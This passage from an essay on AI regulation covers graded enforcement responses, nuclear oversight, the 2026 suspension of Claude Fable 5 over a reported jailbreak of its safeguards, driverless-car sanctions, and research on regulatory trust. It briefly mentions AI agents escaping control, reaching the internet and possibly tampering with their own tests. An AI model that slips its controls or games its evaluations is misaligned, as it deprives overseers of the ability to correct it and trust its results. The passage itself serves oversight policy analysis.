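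- officials cannot name the claim that an order protects;
- most findings concern documents, and few concern how the assistant behaves;
- the company asks permission for decisions that the authorisation leaves to it;
- engineers choose systems because they are easy to document;
- the company's first explanation after an incident is that it followed instructions.

It has probably become too light if:

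- findings stay open past their deadlines without consequences;
- the company changes a test after a bad result and no official asks why;
- customers or other companies discover serious problems before officials do;
- officials have raised nothing outside their list of priorities for a year;
- officials lose their assignments after the company complains about them.

The last of these may already have happened in banking. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several people who said supervisors had sidelined some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. The Federal Reserve has also made changes in the other direction. It now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors, according to NBC Palm Springs, and is putting one leader in charge of supervision in each of five regions, according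 to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

The number of findings is a poor measure of oversight, because Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of them and still received too little effective oversight. A regulator could get a better idea of what it is missing by sending in a second team once a year, without showing it the first team's results. Suppose the first team found 12 weaknesses at Developer A and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first team's. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered, and the first team missed about 8. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both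 teams will tend to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find, so the true total is probably higher.

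## Responding to findings, from a question to a suspension

The 16 weaknesses that two inspection teams found at Developer A might range from a badly labelled test log to an assistant that has reached the internet. If the regulator responded to both the same way, it would either overreact to the log or do far too little about the assistant's internet access. A *finding* is a documented conclusion that a condition, claim or safeguard has failed or weakened. A *graded response* is a published scale of regulatory actions that get stricter as findings get more serious, so a developer knows roughly what to expect before anything goes wrong.

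Officials can take each finding through seven steps:

1. Confirm it, by repeating the measurement or checking it against another source.
2. Grade its seriousness, according to which claim has weakened, how much harm could follow and how fast.
3. Hear the developer. Officials send it the evidence and a preliminary grade, and it has a few days to correct mistakes or explain.
4. Choose the least intrusive action that is adequate. The test for micromanagement helps with "intrusive", and the grade with "adequate".
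5. Set a deadline that depends on how soon harm could occur, not on how busy the engineers are.
6. Verify the repair by testing the safeguard again. A letter from the company announcing that it has finished is not enough.
7. Close the matter in writing, so that a later team can see whether the same safeguard keeps failing.

For Developer A, the published scale might look like this:

| Grade | Example | First response | Deadline |
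|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Test records filed late | A question | 30 days |
| Moderate | A confirmed filter alarm with an unknown cause | A required result: the filter stops 99% of attempts again | 14 days |
| Serious | A confirmed alarm, and the trick is circulating online | A stricter filter setting at once, then a repair and an independent test | 3 days |
| Critical | A successful outside connection | Suspension at the banks affected | Immediate |

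### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known model of graded response is the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They expected regulators to settle most cases by persuasion, which forms the pyramid's wide base. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate and comes down again when it does.

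Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that some companies comply because they want to behave well and others only because they fear the consequences, and that officials often cannot tell which is which. Punishing every company immediately is expensive and alienates those that want to behave well, while relying on persuasion alone lets the others exploit the regulator. A regulator can avoid both problems by starting gently while making clear that it can impose much harsher measures.

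The enforcement pyramid works only if it includes measures between writing a letter and closing the company. Without them, companies will ignore the regulator's threats, because nobody expects it to close a company over a modest breach. Frightened officials may also close a company because they have no other measure that would work.

The pyramid's main weakness for AI is that it escalates according to how a company behaves, and a cooperative developer can still have a dangerous model. *Smart Regulation* (Gunningham and Grabosky, 1998) accepts that gradual escalation is unsuitable where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. An AI regulator could base its first response on the seriousness of the finding, then move up or down the scale according to the developer's behaviour.

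### Colours and columns at American nuclear plants

Since 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based its response to findings on how serious they are, under its Reactor Oversight Process. The process uses performance indicators, which operators report every quarter, and inspectors' findings. Each result gets a colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. The colour of a finding depends on how much the problem raised the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, if engineers can calculate that increase. An increase of up to one in a million per year is Green, up to one in 100,000 is White, and up to one in 10,000 is Yellow.

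Only a review panel can make a preliminary grading above Green, according to NRC guidance, and the operator can then reply in writing or at a conference before the grade becomes final. An operator may appeal, but the finding counts against it in the meantime. A table called the Action Matrix then determines what happens next. This is a simplified version of the one in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the current manual:

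| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Carries out normal inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | Other White results | Inspects the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow result | Checks independently how far the problem extends, and normally meets the operator in public |
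| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | Several Yellow results, or one Red | Inspects the plant in depth and records in a letter what the operator must do to leave the column |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, reviewed the process's first ten years in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011). In an average quarter, 80 reactors were in the first column, 17 in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and none in the fifth. This distribution is close to the one Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

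The NRC's rules for closing a finding are worth copying. If an indicator returns to Green before inspectors have checked the repair, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the indicator's previous colour, which keeps the matter open until they have. Developer A's regulator could likewise keep a filter alarm open until inspectors have checked the repair, even if the next four weeks look normal. NRC managers can depart from the matrix, but the agency's top staff official must approve each exception and inform the commissioners. In 2015, for example, that official put the Monticello plant in the second column instead of the fourth, according to NRC records.

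UCS considers the Palo Verde plant in Arizona the system's best success. Its owner at first dismissed the warning signs as isolated events and statistical anomalies. Each time the plant dropped to a worse column, more inspectors came and found more of the kind of events the owner had called isolated. This continued until the owner replaced the plant's senior managers and performance recovered.

The worst failure was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. A month later, the NRC presented an assessment ranking the plant among the best in the country for the preceding year. Because the NRC thought Davis-Besse was doing well, it had sent inspectors to worse plants in the region. The few who remained found little, which seemed to confirm the plant's good record. The indicators didn't help either, as government auditors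 found in 2006 that they were Green more than 99% of the time.

UCS also suspects that the NRC has sometimes chosen a colour to suit the number of inspectors available. Its evidence is circumstantial, consisting of accounts from unnamed insiders and a suspiciously even spread of problem plants across the NRC's four regions. But the incentive exists, and Developer A's regulator would have it too. That regulator has 815 working days to spare and each large examination takes 360, so a third serious finding in one year would leave it short of staff. The officials who grade findings should therefore not also manage the staff budget.

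### The 2026 changes to nuclear oversight

The NRC recently loosened the system through two decisions of January 26, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer affect the plant's column, although inspectors still follow them up. The NRC also no longer adds white results together. Previously, three in one broad area could put a plant in the third column.

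*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* support the first change but argue that the second is premature, because ignoring self-identified findings might already reduce the count enough for the old threshold to work properly.

In March the commissioners also cut routine inspections. Together with savings from 2025 and other security savings, the changes reduce inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). A large engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of annually, and some checks of emergency preparedness every two years (Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). In April the commissioners roughly halved the resources for security inspections (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*).

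The NRC justifies the reductions by saying that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Ninety of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 (NRC, 2026), but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davis-Besse was in the top category too. One of the inspections the commissioners reduced examines how well operators find and correct their own problems. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets it at once every three years, with two fewer inspectors. Davis-Besse passed an inspection of this kind in 2001, so frequency alone would not have caught the plant's problems, but a smaller team is unlikely to do better.

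The commissioners ordered later reviews, including an overall assessment, and staff may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But fewer inspectors may be slower to notice a decline.

An AI regulator should be especially wary of the rule that White results never add up. Suppose the share of malicious requests that Developer A's filter blocks falls from 99% to 98%, while the share of code that programmers approve without reading rises from 3% to 8%. Each change looks modest, but if the two failures are independent, the chance that a malicious request gets through the filter and the resulting code goes unread rises more than fivefold, from 0.03% (0.01 × 0.03) to 0.16% (0.02 × 0.08).

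### Confirming Developer A's filter alarm

Developer A's weekly filter alarm, set at 11 misses in 500 attempts, goes off by chance in about 1.3% of weeks. Suppose the regulator treats an alarm as confirmed only if a second batch of 500, run the next day, also produces at least 11 misses. The chance of a false confirmation in any one week is then 0.0132 × 0.0132, or about 0.017%. The chance of at least one in 52 weeks is about 0.9%.

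The price is that the regulator misses more real failures. If the filter has fallen to 97%, each batch has an 88.5% chance of reaching 11 misses, so both do in only 78% of weeks (0.885 × 0.885). A second week of testing raises the chance of a confirmed alarm to 95%. A smaller decline is much harder to catch:

| Rule for a confirmed alarm | At least one false confirmed alarm in a year | Catches a fall to 97% in a given week | Catches a fall to 98% within four weeks |
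|---|---|---|---|
| 11 misses in the first batch | 50% | 88.5% | 88% |
| 11 in the first batch and 11 in the second | 0.9% | 78% | 53% |
| 11 in the first batch and 8 in the second | 9% | 87% | 79% |

The third rule is probably the best. It produces one false confirmed alarm roughly every 11 years and recovers nearly all the detection that the stricter rule loses. If every confirmed alarm led to suspension, a regulator would want the second rule instead, because a mistake would do much more harm. Officials should therefore decide how much evidence to require based on how severe the response is, and a moderate first response lets them act on less.

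The second batch is useful only if it is new, because repeating the same tricks the next day will produce the same misses. Even with new tricks, the second rule has about a one-in-three chance each year of confirming a false alarm if each batch is really 50 tricks in ten versions each. The regulator should ask different testers to write the second batch, and look at how many separate tricks worked as well as the total.

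### When not to wait

Whether to wait a day for the second batch depends on what could happen in that day. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day. A filter that blocks 99% of them lets through 10, and one that blocks 97% lets through 30. After a first alarm, the chance that the filter's rate has really fallen is about 40%, assuming as before that such a fall is present in 1% of weeks. So a day's delay would allow, on average, 8 extra successful attacks (0.4 × 20).

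If suspending the assistant for a day costs the banks $2 million, an immediate suspension is worthwhile only if each success does more than $250,000 of damage. If Developer A can instead stop the extra attempts with a stricter filter setting, and the only cost is $100,000 a day in refused legitimate requests, the stricter setting is worthwhile if each success does more than $12,500 of damage. A cheap measure that officials can quickly reverse is often better than either waiting or suspending. But averages are a poor guide if a single success could be catastrophic.

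There are also situations in which a regulator should act first and hold the hearing afterwards:

- The evidence already disproves a claim, as one confirmed outside connection would.
- Somebody is exploiting the weakness now.
- The harm could spread beyond the developer's control, for instance because a thief has copied the model's weights.
- The developer or the model may have tampered with the tests, in which case a second test would prove little.

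Stopping an internal test is usually much less disruptive than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on the test. OpenAI's staff could have halted their hacking evaluation after the alert of June 27 with some loss of research time.

Emergency powers are easy to abuse, because officials use them when they have the least information. Developer A's authorisation could limit them in five ways. On the day an official issues an order, they must state the claim it protects and the evidence for issuing it. The order must cover only the dangerous function, if Developer A can separate that function from the rest. Developer A gets a hearing within two days. The order lapses after a week unless an official who had no part in issuing it renews it. The regulator publishes its reasons within a month, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

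### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used a power with almost none of these limits. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

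At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

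**The legal basis.** Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence in certain countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' offensive abilities gave that concern some factual basis. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented on these grounds. Egan (2026), who has advised the State Department and the National Security Council on law, reaches the same conclusion about this requirement in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

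It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed he already had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that, with enough of those answers, foreign laboratories can train their own models, a method called distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

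Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern and did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the concern to the administration.

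Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Officials may also have acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* mentions reporting of this fear (Hoefer (2026)), but the reporting had only one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

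**The dispute over the weakness.** Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the single demonstration of an attack.

This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but it does not rule out that the same trick could have extracted something more dangerous from Fable. It also comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. Still, the government has published no example of a capability that only Fable had. Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with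 an order to withdraw the model over its safeguards.

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public on July 1, while Mythos remained limited to US organisations that the government had approved (Associated Press (2026)). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these as commitments, some of them continuing existing work, so it is unclear which, if any, the government had demanded.

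No published standard set out what kind of jailbreak justified a suspension or what repair would end one. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House adviser who shares the government's worries about frontier AI complains that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer must do to release a frontier model. Anthropic, which supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, warned that applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

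Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Representative Gregory Meeks criticised the government for making policy by private letter instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Hoefer adds that such decisions accumulate into something like a rule without public consultation. Kessler replied to another member that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security, and said developers now know what his office can do if they ignore the voluntary process.

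The government's best defence is that losing Fable for a few days was recoverable, while a successful attack on critical infrastructure might not have been. Officials also had a credible warning about the model, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This could justify an emergency order on the first evening, but it does not explain why the order lasted 18 days, when officials could have compared Fable with older models in the first few days.

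Officials also lacked the pyramid's middle steps, between a voluntary arrangement and an export ban. With those steps, a regulator could have asked Anthropic that evening to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while both sides tested the bypass. Anthropic already sent individual requests to an older model when its safeguards blocked them.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A regulator could use these scores, but should not let developers set the thresholds. It would also still need to ask whether the developer's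 claims about its safeguards were true.

### Driverless cars

California's handling of driverless cars shows what officials can do when companies need permits to operate. In August 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

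On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, with immediate effect. It cited grounds already in its regulations, including that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and its outside lawyers later concluded that staff had tried to show the whole video over a bad internet connection but had failed to mention the dragging.

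The suspension was severe, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV set no end date, but it told the company what to do to apply for reinstatement. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's experience suggests that officials should escalate faster when they cannot trust what a company tells them, because gentler responses depend on information the company provides.

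California's action against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. Several of the company's cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company's own safety analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, which somewhat supports letting the city service continue.

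Separating the dangerous uses of an AI model from the useful ones is harder for a regulator than separating freeways from city streets. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, which is why Fable's new classifier also blocked harmless work. For Developer A, the practical equivalents of a freeway ban would be switching off one tool, excluding one bank or refusing one class of request. Its authorisation should require it to build these controls before they are needed.

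Britain has written a wider range of sanctions into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can send a company a compliance notice, which requires it to correct a breach, or a redress notice, which requires it to put right or compensate for harm. It can also impose fines and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

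The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Frontier AI has no such benchmark, and one would be hard to write because no human does the same work as a model that serves hundreds of millions of people at once. The British sanctions have no track record yet, since the government does not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027.

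## What keeps developers cooperating

Officials can use sanctions only after they learn that something has gone wrong, and the developer usually knows first. A developer could meet every formal duty and still not report a strange test result that no rule covers. Closer monitoring should discourage this, because officials might find the result anyway. But it could also make people feel distrusted and less willing to volunteer information. Researchers have looked for both effects in laboratories, nursing homes, mines and factories, but not yet at AI companies.

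### Three kinds of trust

"Trust" here can mean a developer's confidence in its regulator, the regulator's confidence in the developer, or staff's confidence that they can speak safely. Monitoring affects each differently.

A developer trusts its regulator if it expects officials to treat it fairly and not to take advantage of what it tells them. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, define trust partly as a willingness to be vulnerable. A mining company that describes its own accident gives inspectors evidence they could use to punish it, so it will be frank only if it expects them not to do so. Monitoring damages this trust when it looks like a trap, for example if an official asks Developer A for its failed filter tests to understand the filter and then uses them to justify a fine.

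A regulator needs evidence to justify accepting a developer's reports without checking them, and monitoring provides it. If officials compare 20 of Developer A's log entries with its software records and all 20 match, they have a reason to check fewer next year, but not to stop checking, because a log in which 14% of entries were wrong would still pass that test about one time in 20.

Staff are willing to speak up if they have seen nothing bad happen to colleagues who did. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair studied a company whose mines applied the same corporate safety system differently, and found that trust between workers and managers helped explain why some sites had better safety records than others. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, they report that the official investigation of a collapse at Tasmania's Beaconsfield gold mine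 found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident. Monitoring makes staff less willing to speak up if it lets managers work out who did. Even when a regulator gets on well with a company's executives, the company's engineers may be afraid to say anything.

### Experiments on control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on the drawbacks of control. In each pair of students, one, the agent, received 120 points and chose how many to pass to the other, the principal, who got two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would pass nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so the principal would always gain by imposing it.

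Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the average by about half. Imposing a minimum of 20 made no significant difference to the average, because the extra points from selfish agents roughly offset what generous agents held back. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters fixed the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it.

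A weak requirement can be worse than a strict one or none at all. For example, a vague duty to share "relevant" information might annoy Developer A's engineers without requiring them to reveal anything.

The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment, using its low and medium minimums and 476 students in all. Agents again held something back when controlled, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

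Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic showed in 2011 that the reaction also depends on whether control seems legitimate. As they expected, the hidden costs of control were lower when a minimum requirement did not single out one agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. By analogy, a developer should resent an order addressed to it alone more than a rule that covers all its competitors too. The letter that suspended Claude Fable 5 was addressed to one developer and did not explain the danger.

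### Nursing homes

The most detailed field evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the national government took over inspecting them from the states and introduced 31 standards for the results of care, such as residents' privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They discussed their provisional ratings with staff before writing a report, and the home then had six weeks to object. Researchers followed 410 homes and interviewed their directors.

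In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes improved after inspections in which managers believed they had been treated as trustworthy. They concluded that regulators should begin with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment if a company abuses that trust. The enforcement pyramid, which Braithwaite had helped to design, follows the same logic. But it is hard to tell whether trust caused the improvement. Braithwaite and Makkai also report that inspectors acted more distrustfully towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, so some homes may have been trusted because they were already likely to improve.

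A later analysis, *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), weakens the claim that fair treatment in general improves compliance. It used a second round of inspections, which covered 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first. Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors about several elements of fairness and combined five into a score from 0 to 10. Directors who gave higher scores were much more satisfied with the inspection programme (a correlation of 0.54), but their homes did not clearly improve more. A difference of the full 10 points was associated with meeting 1.5 more of the 31 standards, but the standard error was 2, so this result can't be distinguished from no effect.

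One element, whether directors felt they had had a say, did predict improvement. Directors reported whether they had been able to put their point of view, whether inspectors had taken notice, and whether what they said had influenced the ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite take seriously the possibility that persuasive directors talked inspectors into better marks, but this is unlikely to explain much of the result, because independent inspectors who rated the same 50 homes agreed almost perfectly. The result could also be luck. Testing six elements separately at the usual 5% level gives roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will appear to matter when none does. However, Makkai and Braithwaite had expected this element to be the important one, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

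Inspectors who regularly praised good work also got better results. Homes visited by teams one standard deviation above average in their use of praise met about 1.5 more standards at the second inspection, after the analysis allowed for their starting point. Praise takes little effort, and officials can give it without checking any less. Developer A's regulator could praise an engineer's team in writing for finding its own mistake.

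Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, which drew on interviews with the heads of the 410 homes, found partial support for the idea that homes comply better when they think inspectors will detect violations. It found no support for the idea that more certain or more severe punishment improves compliance. Inspectors also depended on what homes told them. Rickwood and Braithwaite's *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994) reported that poor homes were typically not open with inspectors, and that open homes gave inspectors information that helped to improve care.

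### Mines after a prosecution

Mining in the Australian state of New South Wales shows what can happen when a regulator suddenly becomes much tougher. In the 1980s, the state's mine inspectors mostly advised and persuaded. Gunningham called their approach "negotiated non-compliance" and thought it verged on regulatory capture. In 1996, four miners at the Gretley colliery drowned after breaking through into old, flooded workings. Under political pressure, the inspectorate turned to prosecution. A court convicted two companies, two mine managers and a surveyor, although the surveyor won his appeal. The defendants had relied on inaccurate plans from a government department, but the judge held that they should have checked the plans themselves.

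Gunningham and Sinclair conducted 151 interviews at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, and spoke to corporate managers, inspectors and union officials. They concluded that the new approach was as counterproductive as the old one. Companies stopped talking openly to inspectors and withheld information, and the threat of prosecution hindered their own accident investigations and repairs. The industry complained most that courts were imposing heavy penalties on people who were not at fault.

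The interviews can't show whether more miners got hurt, and the researchers could not compare accident figures because the inspectorate had no computerised incident records before Gretley. Mine managers also have an obvious interest in blaming prosecution. Still, a company might understandably stop writing frank accident reports if prosecutors could use them. In *Prosecution for OHS Offences*, Gunningham (2007) looks for a middle path on prosecution, which seems right given that both extremes failed.

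AI companies now have a similar reason to be careful. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own count of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents, so lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

A regulator that loses an industry's trust may also lose access to its experts. NHS Providers' *Trust and confidence in CQC* describes hospital leaders in England who had been proud to serve as specialist advisers to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services. They said they would not do so again because they thought inspections had become fault-finding. NHS Providers represents the hospitals, so this is one side's view. But the risk matters for an AI regulator, which would depend heavily on borrowed specialists and could not easily replace them.

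### When companies keep their promises

In a 2010 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies that promise to police themselves keep that promise. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act.

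Sites were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor records were less likely to follow through. The study was not an experiment, and companies that come forward without a threat may be more conscientious to begin with. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring generally destroys goodwill. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

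That result is a discouraging sign for the White House accord, under which companies have promised to regulate themselves with very little government monitoring. By the same reasoning, officials should not offer lighter oversight to a developer with a bad record in exchange for a promise to improve.

### What carries over to AI companies

The student experiments involved small stakes and a single decision. No competitor could overtake a generous agent, and no third party would suffer if the agent was selfish. Agents withheld what they would have given voluntarily. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is sharing information that nobody has required it to share, such as an engineer's doubts about a test. The experiments give some reason to think clumsy control would reduce such sharing, but they can't show whether a developer would spend less on safety.

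The findings about praise and having a say probably apply better to a frontier developer's staff than to the company as a whole. In a nursing home, the director's pride or resentment can affect the whole organisation. A decision at a frontier developer goes through executives, lawyers and investors, who are less likely to act on hurt feelings. An engineer deciding whether to mention an odd result is in a position more like the director's.

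The effect of a fine also depends on how much money the firm has. The head of an American nursing home association told researchers that homes would pay an unfair fine by cutting spending on food or medical supplies, partly from spite. A $1 million fine would barely affect a frontier developer's finances, so the developer would have no reason to cut its safety team to pay it, but the fine would also do little to deter it.

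None of this evidence fully captures the effect of a race. A developer that expects to lose three weeks by reporting a flaw, and believes a rival is hiding the same one, may keep quiet even if it thinks officials are fair. The closest evidence available is Short and Toffel's finding about competitors, which suggests that companies behave better when they know officials are watching their rivals too.

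### Seven conditions for cooperation

The evidence supports some conditions for cooperation better than others:

| Condition | What it means for Developer A | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Known purposes and criteria | Every request names the claim in the safety case that it concerns | Weak; students resented control less when it protected something |
| Reasons given | Every order states the evidence behind it | Weak; fairness in general made nursing home directors more satisfied but did not clearly improve compliance |
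| A right of reply | The company has a few days to answer a preliminary finding | Moderate; having a say predicted improvement in nursing homes |
| Protected confidences | Officials say beforehand who will see a document and how they may use it | Weak to moderate; interviews suggest mining companies withheld information after prosecutions |
| Lighter treatment for prompt self-reporting | A mistake reported within 72 hours leads to a repair but no penalty | Weak to moderate; industrial sites that came forward without a threat kept their promises more often, but those with poor records did not |
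| Equal treatment of rivals | Every frontier developer gets the same questions | Mixed; experiments and industrial sites support it, but consistency did not predict improvement in nursing homes |
| Credible sanctions for concealment | The company loses its pre-agreed change plan if it hides an incident | Mixed; the chance of detection seemed to matter, but the severity of punishment did not |

Giving reasons and stating a purpose are worthwhile even if the evidence for them is weak, because they take little effort and officials owe them to companies anyway. Confidentiality requires more care, because if a regulator promised never to act on anything a developer told it, the developer could gain immunity by confessing everything. A better rule would stop officials from using a voluntary account in a penalty case but leave them free to establish the same facts from other records. This protection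 has to be written into law, because a regulator can't make promises on behalf of a state attorney general.

Lighter treatment for self-reporting and sanctions for concealment work best together. For example, suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in delays, and officials have a 20% chance of discovering it if the developer says nothing. If they do, the developer bears the same $5 million plus a penalty. With New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, concealment costs an average of $1.2 million (0.2 × $6 million), so a developer that considered only expected cost would not report the incident.

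The regulator could change this in three ways:

- Raise the penalty. It would have to exceed $20 million before reporting became cheaper (0.2 × 25 = 5).
- Detect more. With a 50% chance of discovery, a penalty just above $5 million would be enough.
- Make reporting less costly. If a prompt report led only to a $1 million repair, honesty would be cheaper even with New York's existing penalty.

The last option is attractive because it doesn't need very large fines. The nuclear regulator's decision to stop counting White findings that operators identify themselves follows similar reasoning. But leniency should apply only to the punishment. If Developer A's filter is letting attacks through, the company has to tighten it immediately, whoever found the problem. A company that reports the same failure for the third time should get less leniency than it did the first time.

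Real companies are less calculating than this, and the nursing home evidence suggests that some people comply for other reasons. A rule that makes honesty the company's better option is still useful, because a conscientious employee then does not have to persuade the company to act against its own interests.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had promised in September to admit more outside evaluators, so the dismissals raised the question of whether its staff could safely talk to those evaluators.

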